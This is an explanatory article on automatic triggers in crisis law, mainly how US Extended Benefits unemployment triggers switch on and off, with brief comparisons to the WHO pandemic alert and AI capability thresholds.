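# Automatic triggers in crisis law: unemployment benefits, pandemic alerts and AI thresholds

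## What an automatic trigger is and how it works

On May 3, 2020, people in Minnesota who had run out of regular unemployment benefits could begin to draw extra weeks without any legislature voting to turn them on. The law starts the extra weeks when a state's rate of benefit claims reaches 5 percent and is also well above that of earlier years. Minnesota's rate had reached 5.54 percent, according to the Department of Labor's *Notice of a Change in Status of the Extended Benefit (EB) Program* (2020).

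Minnesota's extra weeks of unemployment benefits came from an automatic trigger. This is a rule, set in advance, that starts or stops a measure when a stated condition is met, without a new political decision. Governments write such rules when they expect to need a measure quickly and doubt that they will agree on it in time. The program behind Minnesota's payments, Extended Benefits, dates from 1970. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Germany tied school closures to infection counts. More recent rules tie the duties of artificial intelligence (AI) developers to the amount of computation used to train a model, or to dangerous abilities the model shows in tests.

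The law professor Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, divides a trigger into "trigger conditions" and "trigger consequences". He distinguishes triggers, which make a sudden change, from indexing, which moves a figure by small regular steps, as when tax brackets rise with prices. He also describes "alarm bells", which go off under set conditions but only put pressure on Congress to act. According to the summary of Kamin (2016), *In Good Times and Bad*, alarm bells are easier to write than triggers, but Congress may ignore them. An expiry date forces lawmakers to return to a subject, but the date may have nothing to do with conditions at the time.

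### The parts of a trigger

A trigger's indicator is the quantity used to decide when it acts. In Minnesota this was the insured unemployment rate, the number of people claiming regular benefits as a percentage of the workers covered by unemployment insurance. The rate was averaged over 13 weeks so that one bad week could not set off the trigger. The threshold is the level of the indicator at which the trigger acts, here 5 percent. Extended Benefits adds a lookback, a requirement that the rate also be higher than in earlier years by a set ratio. Minnesota's rate had to be at least 120 percent of its average for the same period in the previous two years.

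Someone then has to certify that the threshold has been crossed. For Extended Benefits, the head of the state agency makes the finding and the Department of Labor publishes it, under a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw. The finding is more a matter of arithmetic than judgment, and publication is a formality. Minnesota's notice appeared on May 18, two weeks after the benefit period began.

Certification activates the measure, which may be a payment, a closure or a duty to report. A switch-off rule sets the condition for ending it. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Extended Unemployment Benefits*, a benefit period lasts at least 13 weeks and runs through the third week after the state goes "off". No new period can begin until the 14th week after the last one ends. The current text, in the Minnesota Statutes (2025), defines "off" as the absence of "on". Because the lookback is part of "on",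 a state can go "off" when its rate is still high but no longer exceeds that of earlier years.

A threshold may become outdated after a decade, so a trigger also needs a procedure for updating it. If a statute sets the number, changing it requires another statute. A legislature can instead let an agency set the number. The agency can revise it sooner but answers less directly to voters.

The remaining part is the power to override the trigger by stopping the measure when the indicator's conditions are met, or starting it when they are not. A legislature has this power whether or not the law creating the trigger includes it, since it can switch a trigger off by the same procedure that enacted it. Kamin therefore considers triggers a weak way to restrain a determined majority. He thinks they work better against delay, when most lawmakers want the result but cannot coordinate, or when one group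 can block a bill.

### Proxies, errors and lead time

Lawmakers can rarely measure what they care about directly, so they use a proxy, an indicator that is easy to measure and roughly tracks it. Extended Benefits exists for people who cannot find work, and the claims rate is a proxy for their number. It is also more current than the survey-based unemployment rate. States report claims weekly, with a lag of about two weeks, while the unemployment rate is monthly and often several weeks old.

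The insured unemployment rate is also distorted because it leaves out people who do not qualify for benefits. Florida's rate had been low for years, partly because of a strong job market and partly because of the state's tight eligibility rules, according to Brookings' *Unemployment Insurance Extended Benefits will lapse too soon without policy changes*. Florida did not pass 5 percent until June 7, 2020, six weeks after the program had switched on in Connecticut, Michigan and Rhode Island.

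A trigger misses when it fails to act although the measure is needed. By August 2, 2020, South Dakota was the only state without Extended Benefits. Its claims rate had still not reached 5 percent, although its survey-based rate, like every other state's, was high enough to satisfy an alternative trigger that states may adopt. A false alarm occurs when the trigger acts and the measure is not needed. Alaska's economy is seasonal and its claims rate swings widely, so a 5 percent threshold alone might trigger crisis benefits in an ordinary slack season. The lookback guards against this by comparing each period with the same period in earlier years.

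Lowering a threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Nie, who studies natural-resources policy, calls where to set the threshold the most difficult question about triggers, and reports that some interests want it set cautiously enough that action begins before an ecosystem is in trouble. No formula can determine the right threshold, because it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A few unneeded weeks of benefits cost money, while an unneeded school closure makes children miss lessons and a closure that comes too late may lead to deaths.

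Lead time is the interval between the trigger acting and the measure taking effect. In Minnesota it was about two weeks, from the week that ended on April 18 to the start of the benefit period on May 3. Paying people whose claims a state already handles takes little preparation. Other measures take far longer to prepare, and if preparation starts only when the threshold is crossed, the protection arrives late. One remedy is the "buffer" that the Carnegie Endowment describes in a 2024 primer on AI safeguards. It requires a developer to have safeguards ready once tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near. A buffer gains time but causes more false alarms.

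### Four degrees of automaticity

Laws differ in how much discretion officials have once a threshold is crossed. Under Extended Benefits, the state must pay once the claims rate satisfies both the threshold and the lookback, and no official may decide that a particular downturn doesn't warrant the payments.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the law's most heavily regulated class if the computation used to train it exceeds a stated amount. The developer may try to rebut this presumption, but it has to make the case, and the European Commission decides whether to accept it.

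The pandemic emergency is the higher of two global health alerts. Governments added it in 2024 to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. The Director-General of the World Health Organization uses judgment to decide whether an outbreak meets the listed criteria, and no number of cases triggers the alert automatically.

A voluntary if-then commitment is a promise made by the party it restrains. An AI developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if they are not ready. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get such help from it. A regulator could enforce the same commitment. Without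 a regulator, the company chooses the threshold, arranges the tests and interprets the results.

The pandemic emergency and the voluntary if-then commitments are only partly automatic. As with Extended Benefits, somebody has written down beforehand what should follow from a finding, but nothing follows until a person exercises judgment or a company keeps its word.

### The case for deciding in advance

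The most obvious advantage of an automatic trigger is that it adjusts policy quickly. Kamin observes that Congress tends to make large changes and then leave a subject alone for years, so the policy fits conditions less and less, a problem he calls "policy drift". Hammond (2024) finds the same drift in American anti-poverty programs and proposes triggers and indexing to correct it. A trigger needs no new vote or agency decision, and lawsuits are unlikely to delay it. In 1970, Congress wanted to extend unemployment benefits without the delays and disputes that had come with passing a temporary program in each recession.

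The next advantage is predictability. Firms and households plan around what they expect government to do, and they can plan better with a published formula than with a guess about a future vote. Kamin bases this claim partly on automatic adjustments being small, which is truer of indexing than of triggers. A trigger's rule is easy to predict, but its effect on a given person may depend on a tenth of a point. Someone who runs out of benefits in a state at 4.9 percent may get nothing, while a neighbor across the border at 5 percent gets another 13 weeks.

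Deciding early can also make agreement easier, because nobody yet knows who will gain or lose. Kysar (2019), in *Dynamic Legislation*, draws on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people choose fairer rules when they do not know how those rules will affect them. She applies it mainly to the procedural rules of Congress, but she also argues that self-adjusting laws are less useful to lobbies because it is harder to identify who will benefit from them in the future. This protection fails if the indicator is narrow enough. US law already exempts a type of children's wooden arrow from an excise tax, and describes the arrow so exactly that only one company benefits. Kysar suggests that lawmakers could go further and make the tax relief grow automatically whenever that company's market share fell.

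Uncertainty about timing can help in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment argues that people who expect dangerous AI capabilities next year and people who think they will never arrive can both accept an if-then commitment, because the doubters expect to have to do little beyond the testing.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Economists have another argument for rules, which applies even when legislatures act quickly. Until 1977, as Fischer (1988) recounts, discretion seemed the better choice in monetary policy, because a government free to choose could always do what a good rule would prescribe. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this reasoning overlooks how people respond to what they expect the government to do. For example, it may be best for nobody to build on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it may be best to protect them with levees.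 People expect the levees, so they build, and the government ends up paying to protect houses that should not have been built, even though it made a sensible choice at each step.

In their two-period model, people's first decision, x₁, depends on the policy they expect later, π₂. A government that waits to choose π₂ treats x₁ as settled and so ignores ∂x₁/∂π₂, the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision. Its choice is optimal only if that effect is zero, or if changing x₁ would not alter social welfare.

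The argument applies unevenly to crisis law. Kydland and Prescott contrast economic planning with a game against nature, and a pandemic is much closer to the latter because a virus does not react to the prospect of a lockdown. Employers, state governments and AI developers do plan around the rules they expect, so the case for setting binding rules early is stronger for them. Kydland and Prescott also wanted rules to be simple, so that any departure would be obvious, and slow to change, perhaps with a two-year delay before a new rule took effect. They made an exception for emergencies, which makes their paper harder to use in defense of a trigger that operates during one.

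Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing: a rule's content is set before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to interpret and apply, and people find it harder to tell in advance what a standard requires of them. On this reasoning, a precise formula suits a decision that recurs often. States check their claims rates every week, so the work of drafting the Extended Benefits trigger is spread over thousands of uses. Pandemics are rare and differ from one another, so the case for a list of criteria like the World Health Organization's is stronger there than in unemployment insurance.

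### The case against

The main objection to automatic triggers is that people who write a rule cannot foresee the next crisis, and a trigger responds only to the information they chose. Kamin, who favors triggers, concedes this and gives the example of a carbon tax. A formula can raise the tax when emissions exceed a target. But if a new study shows that the climate is more sensitive to carbon than scientists had thought, somebody has to decide what that means for the tax. He argues that triggers work only where a relevant measure exists and lawmakers can specify a suitable response in advance. Both take effort, which Congress must put in before a crisis makes the work urgent.

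Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, is more suspicious of politicians' motives. He found that they adopt triggers to save work, reduce conflict, bind their successors and avoid blame, and that these aims influence which trigger they choose. He warns that once money or restrictions depend on a statistic, the statistic itself becomes a political matter, and policy can become harmfully rigid.

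Some critics add that a trigger lets a past majority govern the current one. Kamin answers that every law has this effect, and that leaving a policy to drift entrenches the drift. Kysar largely agrees, but allows that in narrow cases an automatic adjustment may improve an outdated policy just enough that lawmakers put up with it, when a worse result would have led them to replace it.

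## How Extended Benefits switch on when unemployment rises

Extended Benefits adds weeks to regular unemployment insurance, which the states run under broad federal rules and finance with payroll taxes on employers. Workers who lose their jobs for economic reasons can claim a weekly payment while they look for new ones, provided they earned enough beforehand. Most state formulas replace half of a worker's earlier wages, up to a ceiling. In the 2025 fiscal year the average payment was $464 a week and the average claim lasted 15.4 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. Sixteen pay for fewer, and five of those, including Florida and Tennessee, stop at 12, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation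 Are Available?*

The Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970 created a second layer of benefits for times when jobs are scarce. Where the program is active, people who have used up their regular benefits can draw the same weekly amount for longer. The extension is half as long as the regular benefits, up to 13 weeks, so a worker in a state that pays 12 weeks of regular benefits gets six more. The conditions are stricter than for regular benefits, since recipients must have worked the equivalent of at least 20 full-time weeks in the year the state bases their claim on and may not refuse any job within their capabilities.

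States cannot easily opt out of Extended Benefits, because their employers would lose a federal tax credit. Employers owe a federal tax of 6 percent on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, but they get most of it back as a credit if their state's unemployment law meets federal requirements. One requirement is that the law provide for Extended Benefits, according to the Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016). An employer pays $42 a year per worker with the full credit and would pay $420 without any credit.

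### One mandatory trigger and two optional ones

Every state must have the trigger that Minnesota met in April 2020, which has a 5 percent threshold for the insured unemployment rate (IUR) and a 120 percent lookback. States may add one or both of two other triggers. The program turns on in a state that meets any trigger in its law, and turns off when the state meets none.

The first optional trigger dates from 1976 and took its present form in 1982. It requires an IUR of at least 6 percent and has no lookback, so it can keep the program on when unemployment has been high for years. But states rarely reach 6 percent. Brookings found that in 2009, during the worst recession in decades, only seven states would have qualified through this option, although 38 states and the District of Columbia had it.

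Congress added the other option in 1992 because the IUR trigger had not turned the program on in many states during the recession of the early 1990s. The newer trigger uses the total unemployment rate (TUR), the percentage of the labor force that is out of work, averaged over three months. The TUR must be at least 6.5 percent and at least 110 percent of its level in the same three months of either of the two previous years. A state that adopts this trigger must also adopt a higher tier, which raises the maximum extension from 13 weeks to 20 if the TUR reaches 8 percent and meets the same 110 percent test.

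The two lookbacks also use different baselines. The IUR has to exceed an average of two years, so one bad year makes the test harder to pass, while the TUR has to exceed only the lower of the two years' rates. In *Extended Benefit Triggers* (1994), a study Congress had requested, the Department of Labor found that lookbacks sharply reduce the number of people who can get extended benefits after their regular ones run out. Congress would have to set the threshold substantially lower to reach as many people with a lookback as without one.

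### Counting claims and surveying households

Each state calculates its own IUR every week. A reporting handbook, the Department of Labor's *ETA 539* (2019), gives the formula:

IUR = average weekly claims over 13 weeks ÷ number of jobs covered by unemployment insurance

The state then works out the lookback ratio:

lookback ratio = current IUR ÷ [(IUR one year ago + IUR two years ago) ÷ 2]

The insured unemployment rate (IUR) divides recent claims by an older employment figure, the average over the first four of the last six completed quarters. For a week in late March 2006, that average covered the 12 months ending in June 2005. Early in a slump, the average includes jobs that have since been lost, which makes the IUR slightly too low.

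The handbook leaves officials little room to influence the result. States have to adjust the claims count for holidays, storms and computer failures, but they should use formulas chosen in advance. Once an employment figure has turned the program on or off, nobody may revise that figure for the purpose of the trigger.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the national unemployment rate, bases the TUR on a monthly survey of households. The TUR includes many people the IUR omits, such as the self-employed, people looking for a first job, and unemployed people who never filed a claim. The IUR also excludes people once they exhaust their regular benefits, even if they then receive Extended Benefits. The IUR is often much lower than the TUR in the same state.

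This makes the IUR sensitive to a state's own policy. If a legislature cuts regular benefits from 26 weeks to 12, long-term claimants leave the count sooner, and the IUR falls even if nobody has found work. The cut therefore makes it harder to trigger Extended Benefits, for which the state would have to pay half. Brookings expected states under financial pressure to restrict regular benefits after 2020, and warned that this would lower their IURs.

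The Bureau also adjusts the TUR for seasonal changes, while states leave the IUR unadjusted. In Alaska, Extended Benefits has historically started in January or February and ended in June or July, according to the Alaska Department of Labor's *State Extended Benefits*. The mandatory trigger's lookback should keep an ordinary winter from switching benefits on, but Alaska has also adopted the 6 percent option, which has no lookback.

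Officials also calculate the lookback ratios for the two rates differently. The IUR comes from a full count of claims, and officials truncate its ratio, dropping the extra digits, so 119.9 percent fails the 120 percent test. The TUR comes from a sample and so contains sampling error. Since April 2011 the Department of Labor has rounded the TUR's ratio to the nearest whole percent, and it wrote this practice into its regulation in 2016. Suppose a state's TUR is 6.9 percent, up from 6.3 percent, the lower of the rates from the two previous years. The ratio is 109.5 percent, which rounds to 110, so workers get up to 13 more weeks of benefits, whereas truncating the ratio to 109 would have made the state fail the test.

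### Two answers for one labor market

A state might have an IUR of 5.4 percent, up from 4.8 percent a year earlier and 4.6 percent the year before that. The two earlier rates average 4.7 percent, and 5.4 ÷ 4.7 is 1.149, or 114 percent after truncation. The state is above the 5 percent threshold but fails the lookback, which would require an IUR of at least 5.64 percent.

The same state has a TUR of 7.0 percent, after 6.5 and 6.2 percent in the two previous years. The current rate is 108 percent of 6.5, which is too low, but 113 percent of 6.2, which is high enough. The ratio needs to be high enough for only one of the two years, so the program is on if the legislature has adopted the TUR trigger and off otherwise.

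| Trigger | Rate required | Lookback required | Maximum extension | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory IUR | 5% | 120% of the two-year average | 13 weeks | Off (5.4%; 114%) |
| Optional IUR | 6% | None | 13 weeks | Off (5.4%) |
| Optional TUR | 6.5% | 110% of either year | 13 weeks | On (7.0%; 113%) |
| Optional TUR, higher tier | 8% | 110% of either year | 20 weeks | Off (7.0%) |

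In this example, the two triggers give different results because their lookbacks differ, not because the IUR leaves some people out. With the TUR's more lenient lookback, the IUR would also pass, since 5.4 percent is 117 percent of 4.6 percent. With the mandatory trigger's lookback, the TUR would fail, since it would have to reach 7.62 percent.

### From the threshold to the first payment

As in Minnesota, payments begin in the third week after the week in which the state meets the conditions. In an example from the handbook, the state's report is due in Washington on a Thursday morning and benefits begin that Sunday. The handbook's dates and the Department of Labor's notices from 2020 show the same short delay for the IUR trigger as for the TUR, although the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) describes a period started by an IUR trigger as taking effect immediately.

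Benefits must stay on or off for at least 13 weeks, which prevents a state whose rate hovers around 5 percent from starting and stopping payments every few weeks. This rule can also delay benefits when unemployment rises again soon after they end. In another of the handbook's examples, a state triggers off based on the figures for the week ending March 11, and its benefit period ends on April 1. If a factory closed the next week and claims soared, the state still could not start a new period until the beginning of July.

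### Why the faster indicator changed between 2009 and 2020

Brookings reports that 46 states and the District of Columbia met the TUR test in late 2009, while only 21 states met the IUR test. It attributes the gap to employers' tendency, early in a downturn, to lay off workers who do not qualify for regular benefits. Those workers raise the TUR at once but never enter the IUR. The IUR's stricter lookback probably widened the gap too, as in the imagined state above, so the difference cannot be attributed to the choice of indicator alone.

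The order was reversed in 2020. By the end of May, the insured unemployment rate (IUR) had turned the program on in 42 states and the District of Columbia. Only 33 states had a total unemployment rate (TUR) high enough to do so, even counting states that had not adopted the TUR trigger. Seven states, including California, Georgia and Ohio, passed the IUR test in the week ending April 25, and the Department of Labor announced that their residents could collect extra weeks of benefits from May 10.

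A 13-week average can respond quickly to a sudden crisis, such as the one that began in March, if the change is large enough. If a state's weekly claims rate jumps from 1.5 percent to 15 percent and stays there, the average reaches 4.6 percent after three weeks and 5.7 percent after four. In a milder slump, where the rate jumps from 2.5 percent to 5.5 percent, the average takes 11 weeks to reach 5 percent. It takes even longer if claims climb gradually, as in most recessions.

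The TUR lagged in 2020 because the survey figures were published more slowly, not because of averaging. The national unemployment rate hit 14.7 percent in April. A state with that rate, after 4 percent in both February and March, would have had a three-month average of 7.6 percent, well above the threshold. But by the time April's TUR was available, Extended Benefits had already switched on in many states.

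The IUR's head start had limited value to workers because they had other benefits to use first. In a typical state, people laid off in 2020 had 26 weeks of regular benefits, then 13 weeks of emergency benefits that Congress had approved in March. Someone who lost a job at the end of March would not have needed Extended Benefits until about the end of December. For that person, whether the program was still on in the new year mattered more than whether it started in May or June. The same lookbacks that delay the program's start can also end it while unemployment is high.

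### Who pays, and why states drop the TUR trigger

Under permanent law, the federal government and the state each pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, using taxes on employers. In practice, the federal share can be slightly smaller because it is subject to automatic budget cuts, which the Department of Labor put at 5.7 percent for fiscal year 2026, and because it excludes benefits for former employees of state and local governments.

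A state legislature that adopts the TUR trigger agrees to spend more on the state's half of Extended Benefits just when its unemployment fund is weakest. A recession raises spending on regular benefits and reduces payroll tax revenue, and a state that runs out of money has to borrow from the federal government. By the end of the 2020 fiscal year, 19 jurisdictions owed a total of $34.1 billion. If a state does not repay its loan within about two years, its employers may face a higher federal tax.

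That calculation changes when Congress covers the full cost, as it did after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic. A state that declines the TUR trigger then saves almost nothing and denies its residents federal money. The National Employment Law Project (2009), which campaigns for workers' rights, reported that twelve states had the trigger in early 2009, when full federal funding began. The Congressional Research Service (2011) reported that 26 more had adopted it temporarily by August 2011.

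Nearly all the temporary laws listed in the Department of Labor's *Extensions and Special Programs* (2011) ended the trigger three or four weeks before the last week of full federal funding. Benefits continue until the third week after a state's trigger switches off, so legislatures probably chose the early date to avoid paying for even one week at the ordinary rate.

Spending rose with federal funding, although the recession also drove it up. Extended Benefits cost about $20 million in 2008, $4.1 billion in 2009 and $11.9 billion in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance: Programs and Benefits* (2019).

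The cycle repeated in the pandemic. Only 11 states had the TUR trigger in February 2020, before Congress again took over the cost. By August, 19 had it, and the People's Policy Project's *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers* (2021) listed 25 jurisdictions with it in March 2021. Thirteen of the 25 had tied their triggers to the federal money, which ended in September 2021. Texas law requires the state to adopt the TUR trigger by regulation whenever full federal funding is available.

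In March 2021, the People's Policy Project, a think tank, found that Extended Benefits was off in Arizona, Hawaii, Louisiana, Maryland and Mississippi solely because those states had not adopted the TUR trigger. The immediate cost of the benefits cannot explain that choice, because the states would not have had to pay it.

Subtracting the 13 temporary triggers from the 25 leaves 12 states that should still have the TUR option in late 2026, assuming none has changed its law since. They are Alaska, Connecticut, Kansas, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New Jersey, North Carolina, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Vermont and Washington. Eleven already had the trigger in permanent law in 2011, so two rounds of full federal funding have produced almost no lasting adoption. In most of the country, the TUR trigger, which responded better in 2009, takes effect only after Congress votes the money and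 the state then changes its rules. An automatic trigger is supposed to make that kind of political decision unnecessary. The 6 percent IUR option is far more common. At the last available count, in August 2020, 38 states and the District of Columbia had it.

No state is paying Extended Benefits in late 2026. The last to pay them was New Jersey, where a benefit period that began in May 2020 ended on April 9, 2022. Wider adoption of the TUR trigger would make no difference at present unemployment rates. The highest rate in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' latest table, which covers the three months ending in April, is Puerto Rico's 6.1 percent, below the trigger's 6.5 percent threshold.

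## Why Extended Benefits switched off while long-term unemployment was rising

When a state's Extended Benefits (EB) period ends, everyone receiving EB there loses their remaining weeks, even people who have drawn only a few, according to the Social Security Administration. Under the *Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970*, the mandatory trigger switches off once the insured unemployment rate (IUR) falls below 5 percent or no longer meets the lookback requirement.

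Both tests can end benefits too early in a long slump. The IUR leaves out people who have moved from regular benefits to an extension, so it can fall even as they stay out of work longer. The lookback compares current unemployment with that of earlier years, so a state stops meeting it once unemployment was just as high in those years.

### Minnesota in December 2020

Extended Benefits in Minnesota began on May 3, 2020, and ended on December 19. The state's insured unemployment rate for the 13 weeks through November 28 was 4.80 percent, just under the threshold. In the final week, 25,302 people were collecting Extended Benefits.

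Those 13 weeks began at the end of August. Over that period, many workers who had lost their jobs in the spring used up their regular benefits and could move to the federal emergency benefits, and then to EB. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021), in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers in 33 States*, added people on both extensions back into the count. They found that 7.41 percent of Minnesota's workers were still claiming benefits, and that this broader rate was rising around the time EB switched off.

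The gap arises because the statute counts only "individuals filing claims for regular compensation". Suppose a state has one million covered jobs and 80,000 people on regular benefits, so its insured unemployment rate is 8 percent. Six months later, 35,000 of them have moved to an extension, and nobody has found work or newly lost a job. The 45,000 remaining regular claimants give a rate of 4.5 percent, so Extended Benefits switches off just as those 35,000 people come to need it. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at Brookings, called it counterintuitive that a rise in long-term unemployment, a clear sign of a weak labor market, can switch off the benefits meant for the long-term unemployed.

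Minnesota is a less clear-cut case than these figures suggest. Its permanent law includes the optional trigger based on the total unemployment rate (TUR), so EB could end only when the TUR also failed its test, almost certainly by dropping below 6.5 percent. The TUR comes from a survey, and by that measure the labor market had improved a good deal since the spring. Bell and colleagues caution that in 2020 the survey measure missed people who had left the labor force and undercounted people on temporary layoff. Even so, the evidence that the number of long-term claimants was growing in Minnesota is stronger than the evidence that overall unemployment was rising.

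### Thirty-three states and territories

Bell and colleagues, who work with the California Policy Lab, made the same calculation for all 53 states and territories. They took each state's official IUR and EB status from the Department of Labor's weekly notices. They added claims for EB and the federal emergency program to the regular claims used to calculate the IUR, then worked out when this broader rate would have crossed the threshold. They left out claims from a separate pandemic program for the self-employed and others who did not qualify for regular benefits. Including those claims would have made the rates much higher.

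By March 28, 2021, EB had ended early by this standard in 32 states and territories. Michigan was about to become the 33rd, since the Department of Labor had announced that EB there would end on April 17. Michigan's official IUR was 4.5 percent, but 10.3 percent of its workers were claiming benefits when extensions were included, and that figure had improved little since November. Its TUR was 6.4 percent, a tenth of a point below the optional trigger's threshold.

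Some states lost far more time on the program than others. Virginia's official IUR fell below 5 percent on November 15, 2020, and the broader rate would have done so eight weeks later, on January 10, 2021, according to the California Policy Lab's *A Narrow Measure of Unemployment Is Cutting Short Extended UI Benefits* (2021). In Minnesota, the broader rate would still have kept the program on in April 2021.

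The share of claimants drawing EB also varied by state. It was 29.4 percent in Alabama in late September 2020, shortly before the program ended there, and peaked at 23.8 percent in South Carolina and only 6.0 percent in Maryland. The flaw in the trigger is clearer in Maryland, Minnesota, Ohio and South Carolina, where total claims were not declining when benefits stopped, than in Alabama and Virginia, where counting extension claimants would only have postponed the end somewhat.

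Across the affected states and territories, Bell and colleagues count at least 314,841 people who had used EB before it switched off. They call this a lower bound on the number affected because it omits people who would have moved onto EB later had it continued. Congress lengthened the emergency benefits from 13 weeks to 24 on December 27, 2020, and to 53 the following March, so many people who lost EB could return to the emergency program. The available data do not show how many had run out of all benefits.

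The count may also be too high because, for each state, the researchers used the week with the most EB claimants within a month of the switch-off. Some of those people may have found work or used up their benefits before the program ended. The Hamilton Project reported in December 2020 that a worker who received five weeks of delayed payments at once could appear in the claims data as five claims. Such errors had become less common by then, but any that remained would inflate both the number of people and the rebuilt rates.

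The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues that the federal pandemic programs worked so well that people did not notice EB was ending at the wrong times. But those programs depended on votes in Congress. At the end of November 2020, EB was off in 20 states, and the emergency program was due to expire on December 26. The Hamilton Project calculated that about 505,000 people on emergency benefits would lose all unemployment payments that day because their states could no longer move them to EB. Congress renewed the program one day after the deadline.

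### Which Act changed the count

During EB's first decade, people who drew it counted toward the IUR. Sources disagree about which law removed them from the count. In a 2008 report for Congress, *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions*, Whittaker attributes the change to the Omnibus Reconciliation Act of 1980, as do Bell and colleagues.

Documents from the time show that Congress enacted the exclusion of EB claimants in 1981, not 1980. In June 1981, six months after the 1980 Act became law, the House Committee on Ways and Means, in *Expenditure Reductions Under Budget Reconciliation Process* (1981), described current law as counting EB claimants and proposed to exclude them. That October, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-82* (1981) listed the exclusion among the changes in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1981. Price,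 in *1981 and 1982 Changes in the Unemployment Insurance Program*, also attributes it to the 1981 Act. The two laws have almost the same name, and the 1980 Act had also tightened EB with a stricter work test for recipients, which may explain the confusion.

The 1981 Act also raised the thresholds, effective September 25, 1982. The IUR required for the mandatory trigger rose from 4 to 5 percent, and the IUR required for the option without a lookback rose from 5 to 6 percent. Minnesota's 4.80 percent in 2020 would have met the original 4 percent threshold even without the extension claimants. The Act also repealed a national trigger, which had turned EB on in every state when the national IUR reached 4.5 percent.

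### The case for leaving extension claimants out

The House committee explained how the exclusion would work but gave no reason for it. *The Reagan Economic Program*, a policy paper published in April 1981, argued for it on the grounds that counting EB recipients made EB "self-perpetuating". People who ran out of regular benefits stayed in the count for up to another 13 weeks where EB was on, but dropped out where it was off.

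Suppose that 4.6 percent of a state's covered workers draw regular benefits and another 0.8 percent draw EB. If both groups count, the rate is 5.4 percent and the program stays on. Now suppose a neighboring state has the same shares of workers on regular benefits and workers who have run out of them, but its program is already off. Nobody there draws EB, so the rate is only 4.6 percent and the program stays off.

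The objection is sound, but the effect it describes is limited. Under the mandatory trigger nobody can draw EB for more than 13 weeks, so when layoffs subside, EB claims fall some months after regular claims. Counting EB recipients therefore delays the switch-off without preventing it. The delay could be much longer if the count also included people on emergency federal benefits, as in the calculation by Bell and colleagues, because Congress can keep lengthening those benefits.

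That difference matters in Minnesota, where EB recipients never made up more than 10.8 percent of claimants, or roughly 0.8 of a percentage point of the broader 7.41 percent rate. Adding back only EB recipients would have put the IUR between 4.8 and 5.6 percent, which might have kept the program on, but not by a wide margin. Most of the gap between the official and broader rates came from the emergency program.

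The program could also prolong itself if people with more weeks of benefits took longer to find work and so kept unemployment high. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) tested this with five decades of data by comparing states that had chosen different EB options. Extensions had substantial effects on the unemployment rate when benefits were shorter, but minimal effects when benefits already lasted a long time, as in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. The concern is therefore more serious in a mild recession, when EB may be the only extension, than in a deep one where Congress has already added many weeks. Leaving EB recipients out of the IUR does not remove this effect, since people who stay unemployed longer also raise the TUR.

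The case for the changes as a way to save money has better support. *The Reagan Economic Program* estimated that the administration's whole package of EB changes would save $1.2 billion in 1982. *An Analysis of the 1981-82 Changes in the Extended Benefit Program* (Corson and Nicholson, 1985) found that the changes Congress made shrank the program significantly, especially when unemployment was fairly modest, and that the new trigger rules accounted for most of the reduction. It also concluded that EB had become more concentrated in places and periods of high unemployment, as its reformers intended.

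This finding covers both the higher thresholds and the exclusion, but the better targeting probably comes more from the thresholds. Higher thresholds withhold benefits where relatively few people are claiming, while the exclusion can withhold them where many people have been claiming for a long time.

*The Reagan Economic Program* called for abolishing EB. If EB survived, the paper recommended a trigger based on the total unemployment rate (TUR), arguing that it would better reflect whether jobs were available. Because the TUR does not depend on who receives benefits, it does not exclude claimants or treat identical states differently. The 1994 Department of Labor study found that TUR triggers also reached substantially more people who had exhausted their regular benefits than IUR triggers did.

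The Hamilton Project found, however, that of the 20 states where EB was off at the end of November 2020, only six would have had it on with the TUR trigger: Arkansas, Colorado, Florida, Kentucky, Maine and Tennessee. Whether EB ended too soon in the other 14 depends on whether one judges by the survey or by the number of people still drawing benefits.

### How the lookback fails in a long slump

For simplicity, suppose the IUR and the TUR both jump from 4 percent to 10 percent and stay there.

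| Time since the jump | Current rate | Rates one and two years earlier | TUR lookback (needs 110% of either year) | IUR lookback (needs 120% of the average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 4% and 4% | 250%, passes | 250%, passes |
| 18 months | 10% | 10% and 4% | 250%, passes | 142.9%, passes |
| 30 months | 10% | 10% and 10% | 100%, fails | 100%, fails |

After two years, both lookbacks fail even though unemployment has not fallen. People who need the extra weeks would then get them again only if the TUR rose to 11 percent or the IUR to 12 percent.

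A slow recovery can end benefits sooner under the mandatory trigger. If the rate has fallen from 10 to 8 percent after 18 months, it is only 114 percent of the 7 percent average for the two earlier years, so the program switches off while unemployment is still twice its original level. The TUR lookback test would still be met, because the current rate has to exceed only one of the two earlier rates.

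After the 2008 financial crisis, long-term unemployment did not peak until May 2010, nearly a year after the recession ended, according to Brookings. State unemployment rates stayed high into 2012 and 2013 but were no longer above those of the preceding years. In 2010 Congress temporarily let states lengthen the lookback for both rates from two years to three, and in 2013 it extended that option.

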